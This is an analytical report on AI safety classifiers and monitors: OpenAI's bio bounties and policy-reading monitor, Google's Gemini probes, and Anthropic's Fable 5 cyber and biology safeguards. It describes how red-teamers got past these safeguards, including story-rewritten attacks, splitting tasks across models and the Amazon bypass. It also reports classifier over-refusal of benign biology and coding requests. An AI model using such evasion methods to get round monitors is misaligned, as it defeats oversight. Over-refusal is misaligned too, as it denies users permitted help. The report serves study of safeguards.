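For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation, so entrants had to get past the monitor as well as the model's refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition and cut the number of questions to five. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that this test covered only the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. In mid-2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize and began taking applications for GPT-5.6 on a rolling basis.

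OpenAI's task is narrower than Anthropic's because it asks for one prompt that works on every question, while Anthropic pays for a strategy that participants can adapt somewhat to each question. An attacker with a reliable method that needs a little rewriting each time might not qualify for OpenAI's top prize, but would be just as dangerous as one who did.

The safeguard-testing sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards contain no results from any of these bounties, not even the number of participants, hours or winners. Participants in the 2025 and GPT-5.5 programs can't supply the missing results, because their non-disclosure agreements cover all prompts, answers and findings.

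### Reading the policy at run time

OpenAI describes its current reasoning monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models it released in October 2025. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. Anthropic instead uses its constitution to generate training examples, and the finished classifier applies what it learned from them without being given the full rules.

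A developer can change what a policy-reading model blocks by editing the policy, with no new training data. This saves limited time, because retraining Anthropic's classifiers was already quicker than testing and deploying them. The developer also has to test the edited policy, because a new sentence may change decisions in cases nobody had in mind.

Run-time policies are particularly useful when different users need different rules. OpenAI gives vetted biology organizations some dual-use help that it blocks for other users, but it blocks help with weaponization for everyone. A monitor that labels each response with a category makes this simple, because the system can block different categories for different users. A classifier that outputs only a single harm score can't separate weaponization from advanced vaccine work unless the two reliably get different scores.

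The main disadvantage is that a reasoning model has to process the policy and write out its reasoning for each check. This is too slow and expensive for all traffic, so OpenAI puts a topic filter in front of it. The policy's wording also needs protection, because an attacker who knew it could look for cases it fails to cover, as AISI's testers did.

A policy-reading model's strictness is also harder to set, because the model may return only a decision and not a score. The developer then has no threshold to adjust and has to reword the policy and test the effect.

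OpenAI calls its monitor "specially trained", so the monitor doesn't rely on reading alone. The company hasn't disclosed the training data in its system cards, so we don't know what role, if any, synthetic attacks played. OpenAI does use synthetic examples to train the main model's biology refusals, and it keeps that training separate from the classifiers' so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests.

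Sharma and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned classifier beat a larger model working from instructions. Google's results are less one-sided.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini products. The paper doesn't give the deployed probe's exact design or its flag rate on real traffic.

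Cyberattack requests are hard for a classifier to detect because they look much like requests from defenders, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. The probes read only the prompt and the earlier conversation, so they can't stop an answer partway through.

Google trained its probes on a small set of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 synthetic multi-turn attacks. Security experts selected and labeled the short attacks, and much of the harmless material came from real traffic with personal information removed. Anthropic generated most of its training examples with models, whereas Google used synthetic data mainly to test its probes.

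#### Why long prompts defeat a probe

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the training hardware's memory. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

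A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones because, as in Anthropic's earlier test, harmless text outweighed the attack. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. With token features y_j, its score for one attention head is

score = Σ exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j),

where q determines how much weight each token gets and v determines how harmful it looks. The probe adds up the scores of several heads.

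Even this weighting fails on a long enough prompt. If q · y_j is 8 for one suspicious token and 0 for every other token, the suspicious token has about 2,981 times the weight of any other. It provides 86% of the total weight among 500 ordinary tokens, but only 0.3% among a million. In the tests, the attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

Using the highest token score instead of an average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

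The team chose a compromise design that computes a weighted average within each 10-token window and takes the highest result. The logic is similar to that of Anthropic's 16-token smoothing.

#### Error rates and cost

The table compares several probes against language models prompted with fixed instructions. The last column shows a weighted error in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. AlphaEvolve is Google's system for automated program search.

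| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed rewritten attacks | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
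| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

Kramár and colleagues state at one point that their probes perform better than the language models, but Flash has the lowest weighted error here. The uncertainty is large, so it is fairer to call their performance comparable. The probe's clear advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

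Despite its low weighted error, the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, perhaps because it was trained on so few. It also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which would cause many wrong refusals if a flag alone blocked a request.

The results depended heavily on which model was given the instructions. Pro missed nearly twice as many short attacks as Flash, but it wrongly flagged only 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Pro seems to have applied the same instructions more leniently. The team tried eight other sets of instructions without a significant improvement, so rewording may not be a dependable substitute for a threshold.

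The probe and the language models also failed on different attacks. On prompts altered with publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Known jailbreaks often contain strange text that may trigger a probe, while a story reads like normal writing.

Google's probe and language model therefore work better together, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do. Google's cascade has two thresholds. It allows prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends only those in between to the language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though here too the uncertainty ranges overlap. The high threshold saves some computing, but it also means that the language model never checks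 a harmless prompt that scores above it. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, the more expensive model checks a suspicious case before the system blocks it.

### Searching for probes and attacks automatically

The team also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program many times, scores each version, and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible one.

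Both AlphaEvolve designs that the team chose for comparison used a version of taking the highest token score, an approach the researchers had also developed by hand. In a statistical comparison, the selected probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time, so the two performed about equally. The search produced results as good as those of skilled researchers on this problem, but the researchers still had to build the scoring system and repair it repeatedly.

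A probe's score depends partly on its random starting values, so some apparent progress was luck, and the designs improved less on the test data than during the search. The team reduced this noise by training each design several times.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for generating attacks. In early runs, the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, which led AlphaEvolve to produce jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. The team then changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failure.

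For the final test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a story in a single attempt, and another model checked that the resulting answer was still harmful. A more elaborate method, in which the attacking model revised its prompt after feedback, did not do significantly better. The team calls the test set "adaptive red teaming", but nobody revised the attacks to get past the probe. The team acknowledges that its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

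## Fable 5's cyber classifiers: launch, suspension and return, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's classifiers route cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique but also flags ordinary coding requests more often.

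### Why Anthropic released one model twice

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in a class above Anthropic's Opus line. In April 2026 the company limited access to Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic declared the safeguards ready in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

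The underlying model is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits in particular. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner wouldn't allow. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card, all measured with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
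| Finds a flaw that crashes a fully patched program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Writes a working exploit for a Firefox flaw | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 is almost as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws, but it rarely turns one into a working attack. Sending security requests to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the extra danger and still gives the user an answer.

AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them. The test networks had no human defenders, so the result is limited evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended targets. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, which covers models that still need human help with large attacks. It added the new classifiers anyway because of the model's high scores.

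Anthropic (2026) put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. The alternative was to keep the model from the public until the classifiers could tell attackers from defenders more reliably.

### How the classifiers and the fallback work

Fable 5's cyber safeguard has a probe and a separate classifier, the same two stages as the production system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026.

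To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming. Sharma and colleagues had left such attacks out when training the chemical-weapons classifiers, but by June 2026 Anthropic was using them to train a released safeguard. It hasn't published a comparison of classifiers trained with and without these attacks, so their contribution is unknown.

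The company also gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible. In one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could run for up to 300 turns, so the flag usually came early, but not at the first message. The testing firm 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers reacted to the pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

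A late flag matters less if the earlier turns produce nothing useful. In four other cyber evaluations, which Anthropic ran with blocking instead of fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. These runs tested the classifiers only against attackers who make no effort to evade them.

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. The API instead blocks the request by default and gives a reason, though developers can write their own fallback or switch on Anthropic's. A false alarm is therefore a small annoyance in the apps, but in the API it can stop an unattended job halfway through if the developer hasn't planned for it.

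At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the January system's 0.05% flag rate, because it counts sessions rather than single exchanges. If a session has 100 exchanges and each has a 0.05% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions will contain one. The launch figure also includes flags for biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 handed over most requests, and for attempts to copy the model or build rivals to it, so a security professional can't use it to estimate how often Fable 5 will answer.

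Zvi Mowshowitz defended the tradeoff in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the practical alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus all the time, not Mythos 5. Mowshowitz had found it annoying that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss its own system card, though Opus 4.8 handled those questions well, and wanted Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%. The argument works well for people who rarely deal with security, but those who work on it full-time get much less from Fable 5 because the classifiers redirect much of the work it would do better than Opus.

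### Four categories of cyber use

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the policy the classifiers are meant to enforce. The policy divides cyber work by how useful it is to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
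| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, security training | Allow |

Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Security firms do this routinely, and their requests look just like an attacker's. A classifier can't determine from the text who is asking or who gave permission, so Anthropic verifies customers separately. At launch, security professionals could apply to its Cyber Verification Program for more access to Opus 4.8.

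The safety margin mostly covers low-risk dual use. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask Fable 5 to check the shop's login code for security flaws, planning to fix them before the shop opens. Other models could also find these flaws. But a thief with a stolen copy of the code could send the same request, so Fable 5 may hand it to Opus 4.8. If the owner already knew about a flaw and asked only for a fix, the request would be benign and Fable 5 should answer it.

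Fable 5's policy on finding flaws is hard for any classifier to apply. Anthropic wants to block only searches for flaws that other models can't easily find, but a request to check code looks the same whether its flaws are obvious or subtle, and nobody knows which they are until the search is over. With a wide safety margin, the classifier doesn't have to tell them apart, but it refuses many people like the shop owner.

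### What the tests before launch showed

Anthropic's stated goal was modest, in that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Most testers received a set of realistic attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would be due to the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability.

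Many of these tests targeted a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, rather than Fable 5. It used the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data, but the probe read Opus 4.8's activations instead of Fable 5's.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
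| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, but most of that testing was on Opus 4.8. The test was also short compared with earlier bounties. The February 2025 public challenge produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,000 hours of testing would produce none about 76% of the time. The attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick tries.

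The bounty's rules also made the safeguards harder to break. Participants had no programmatic access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Both single-task jailbreaks were for simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each required preparation specific to its task.

Anthropic's automated red teaming gave the attacker more freedom. The attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to finish a short task, and it could rewind or start again whenever the classifiers stopped it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, and on 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic says the tasks were mostly simple and that it hadn't yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex ones.

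The fall from 57% to 5% is large, but Opus 4.8 is also the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. An attacker who fails with Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 to complete most of these simple tasks. The classifiers keep attackers from using Fable 5's extra ability, but attackers can still get help with tasks that weaker models can do, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise.

Two of the other results seem to conflict. One outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent harmful single questions with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. But AISI's team needed only hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. The likely explanation is that AISI developed its own attack and the other partner used a fixed list.

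AISI stresses that its results were interim and that it spent much of the time adapting its methods to long tasks, so two days isn't a fair measure of the safeguards' strength. When Fable 5 launched, AISI was still working on a complete long attack and hadn't reliably obtained one. Together with the Firefox exploit, this suggests that skilled teams could get partial results within days, as Anthropic had expected.

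### The suspension and the return

This account comes mainly from Anthropic. The US government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12, the government applied export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

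On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organizations, and Anthropic restored it for them before the public version returned. This order makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the model, because Anthropic had vetted those organizations. The safety of the public version depends much more on the classifiers.

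Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

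The 99% figure covers one known technique, and it is good evidence that the company fixed that weakness. Training against a known attack helps less with unfamiliar ones, so the figure is only weak evidence that the classifiers would stop a new technique.

As a result, false alarms increased during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but gave no figure. Even a small increase could affect many people, because software engineering is one of Fable 5's main uses and nearly all such requests are harmless.

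The repair took less than three weeks, including reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Training probably took little of that time, since Anthropic had earlier retrained a classifier in under an hour. The company could change the safeguard without retraining the released model, which supports the view of classifiers as infrastructure. But customers couldn't use the product for 19 days while the company made the change.

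### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the technique got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work inside the safety margin and gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

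The government responded much more severely. One argument for caution is that the reported flaws are only a sample of what the technique might have found. A jailbreak that gets a powerful model to search for flaws might also work on code with flaws that weaker models would miss. Haiku's ability to repeat one demonstration doesn't rule this out. Trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have been more informative, but Anthropic's account describes no such test.

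Some later evidence favors Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards, including those Amazon had got past, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's own account of a test of its safeguards, and even strong safeguards can have a serious weakness.

In September 2026, Anthropic also began allowing all Fable 5.1 users to search source code for flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them. This closely resembles what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, and the original behavior looks less alarming now that Anthropic considers much of this work safe enough to permit. The June bypass could still be a concern, because a safeguard that fails to enforce its own rules may also fail on more serious requests.

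After the launch, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed this claim too, saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also pointed out that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may have written an answer, an outside tester has to check which model wrote it before counting it as a success.

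The dispute led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its safeguards as well as its models. The company also opened a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate such reports.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

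| Axis | What it measures | When the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and other models | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attack takes | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
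| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted person found it through months of work and keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor scores the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. The assessor might raise it because the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, or because the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

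Anthropic's published examples include Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell in a program, the assessor first scores capability gain. The gain is zero because every security scanner already detects this flaw, so scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of how easy the jailbreak is to use or how many people know it. The jailbreak would have received a higher level if a model had found the same flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could.

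Anthropic's account of the Amazon report would give the same result. If other models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. The scale therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over the suspension, which depends on whether an assessor scores only what a tester obtained or also what the technique could probably obtain on a harder target.

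Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools is sensible, because blocking an answer that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But it also means a developer can lower a jailbreak's severity rating by releasing another model that does the same thing without a jailbreak. As models improve, each company could cite the others' models to rate more of its own jailbreaks as informational, even while attacks became easier overall.

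Adding the scores can also give the same total to a well-known, easy technique with a small capability gain and a difficult, secret one with a large gain. The two call for different responses, and the secret one could quickly become far more dangerous if someone published it. Letting the assessor raise a level helps only if the assessor does so. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism.

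### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, Anthropic allows all users to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive it. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The classifier can apply this rule more easily because it no longer has to estimate how hard a flaw will be to find. The rule still blocks some defenders, such as a company checking software it bought, and it allows attackers to search open-source code.

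Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin, because the model underlying Fable 5.1 was better at attacks than its predecessor. Without safeguards, it wrote a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 still blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5, the newest Opus model at the time.

Flagged cyber requests still went to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts on the same test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 in the June results, which is probably why Anthropic didn't use Opus 5 as the fallback. A fallback model has to be good enough to satisfy customers but weak enough that attackers gain little from it, and for cyber work those aims conflict more with each new model.

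In its automated red teaming, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had revised the test and run both models again, so this comparison is fairer than one between the two system cards would be. Outside testers obtained little:

- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. On 24 further scenarios with known flaws, it produced no working exploit.
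- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs ended four sessions with a working exploit, but each time a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 contributed material that its policy allows and was never shown the whole objective. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1, but it reports no test of this. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time will have trouble detecting attacks spread over several conversations or models. Since June, Anthropic has stored all traffic on this class of models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks that span many requests.

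Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers attackers a large gain. A universal jailbreak that took an expert team weeks to find might not qualify, so the claim is narrower than saying that no universal jailbreak was found.

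Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks down about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8.

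Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The 60% drop in blocks can't show this by itself, because blocks also fall when a classifier misses more attacks or when the policy permits more. But attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, so most of the requests that are no longer blocked must come from people with no bad intent, who benefit whether or not more attacks get through.

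The gap between the restricted model and the ordinary ones has also narrowed. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 previously published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that the two are roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests. Anyone can use Opus 5.5, so its safeguards now have to prevent misuse of nearly the same abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) points organizations that need those abilities for defense to an expanded verification program.

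## Rewriting the biology classifier to block less, August 2026

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately had its classifiers send almost every biology question to a weaker model. On August 7 the company announced a retrained classifier that cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday medical and classroom questions, but still blocked professional research.

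### Why the launch classifier covered nearly everything

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. In its June system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a new weapon.

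Anthropic already used classifiers for harmful chemical and biological content on all its recent leading models. But many of a malicious expert team's questions would look like ordinary research, so the company gave Fable 5 an additional classifier that restricts advanced biology more broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmful and legitimate research are hard to separate. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

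Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

The classifier offers less protection against states, partly because no classifier can prevent misuse of a stolen model. The June system card says that a determined, sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights.

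### The harmless questions it caught

The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards, so either Anthropic was already adjusting the classifier or the classifier was inconsistent.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June 2026, sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

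| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how many phases can exist at equilibrium in a mixture of three components, a standard physical chemistry problem.

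Surprisingly, the classifiers in the test blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. But with only 15 questions per subject, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time if the true rates were equal. The high overall block rate is much more certain. Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, but they were designed to detect weapons content rather than restrict a whole subject.

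### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data based on the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more benign requests.

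A patient might paste in a blood test and ask why one liver enzyme is high. The launch classifier would probably have flagged this as biology. The new one is supposed to allow it, because interpreting lab results is one of the uses Anthropic wanted to stop blocking. A toxicologist who asks how a new compound damages the liver uses many of the same words, but Anthropic still wants that request to go to the weaker model. The training data therefore need correctly labeled examples of both kinds of request, and people who know the field have to decide on the labels.

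Retraining is quick, so the team probably spent most of the several weeks writing the rules and testing the results. They could do this work while customers used Fable 5 for other subjects.

### Two ways to get 85% fewer fallbacks

The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and covers biology-related fallbacks across its products. A user of any one product may see a larger or smaller change.

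In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic later described the result more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85% and the new classifier still catches the research requests it should, those requests made up at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch. If the 85% covers only elementary questions, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less.

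Under either description, the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, as was also true of Fable 5.2's cyber blocks. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, of which Anthropic wants to restrict 10,000. The launch classifier flags 90,000 and the updated one 13,500, a fall of 85%. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this could happen.

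| Hypothetical classifier | Restricted requests caught | Restricted requests missed | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,900 | 100 | 80,100 | 11% |
| Retrained, better at telling requests apart | 9,700 | 300 | 3,800 | 72% |
| Old classifier, looser threshold, informative scores | 6,000 | 4,000 | 7,500 | 44% |
| Old classifier, looser threshold, uninformative scores | 1,485 | 8,515 | 12,015 | 11% |

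If the old classifier tends to score restricted requests higher than benign ones, a looser threshold improves precision but lets through 40% of restricted requests. If its scores don't separate the two among the requests it flags, a looser threshold removes correct and false flags in the same proportion, so precision stays at 11% and about 85% of restricted requests get through.

A looser threshold could have had an effect on the launch classifier close to the last case. A classifier trained to recognize biology in general might give a high score to anything clearly about biology, dangerous or not. The outside test fits this explanation, since the classifier blocked high-school biology at least as readily as virology. If so, Anthropic had little choice but to write new rules.

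Anthropic retrained the classifier, so a looser threshold can't fully explain the 85% reduction, but it may be part of the reason. Outsiders would need to know what share of restricted requests, including disguised ones, each version catches to rule that out. Anthropic announced the reduction without publishing a catch rate, a false-positive rate or a jailbreak success rate for the new classifier. Its only statement about coverage was that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

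These figures matter more after the update because disguises have become more useful. At launch, an attacker had to hide that a request was about biology at all. Now it may be enough to make research look like a patient's question or a homework problem.

The update also seems to have reduced safety only slightly. A team capable of developing a new weapon does not need an explanation of what protein is, so blocking such answers helped only as an extra precaution against disguised requests. Anthropic announced no change to the older classifiers for harmful chemical and biological content.

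### Access for life scientists

After the update, Fable 5 still sent dual-use requests to Opus 5, including requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Scientists who need more access can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while its other safeguards stay on. The program also offers more permissive biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. Verification is needed here, as in cybersecurity, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may send exactly the same request.

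Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants by September 1. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organizations, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invite-only. By November, Anthropic had expanded the program and was inviting applications from organizations doing beneficial biomedical research.

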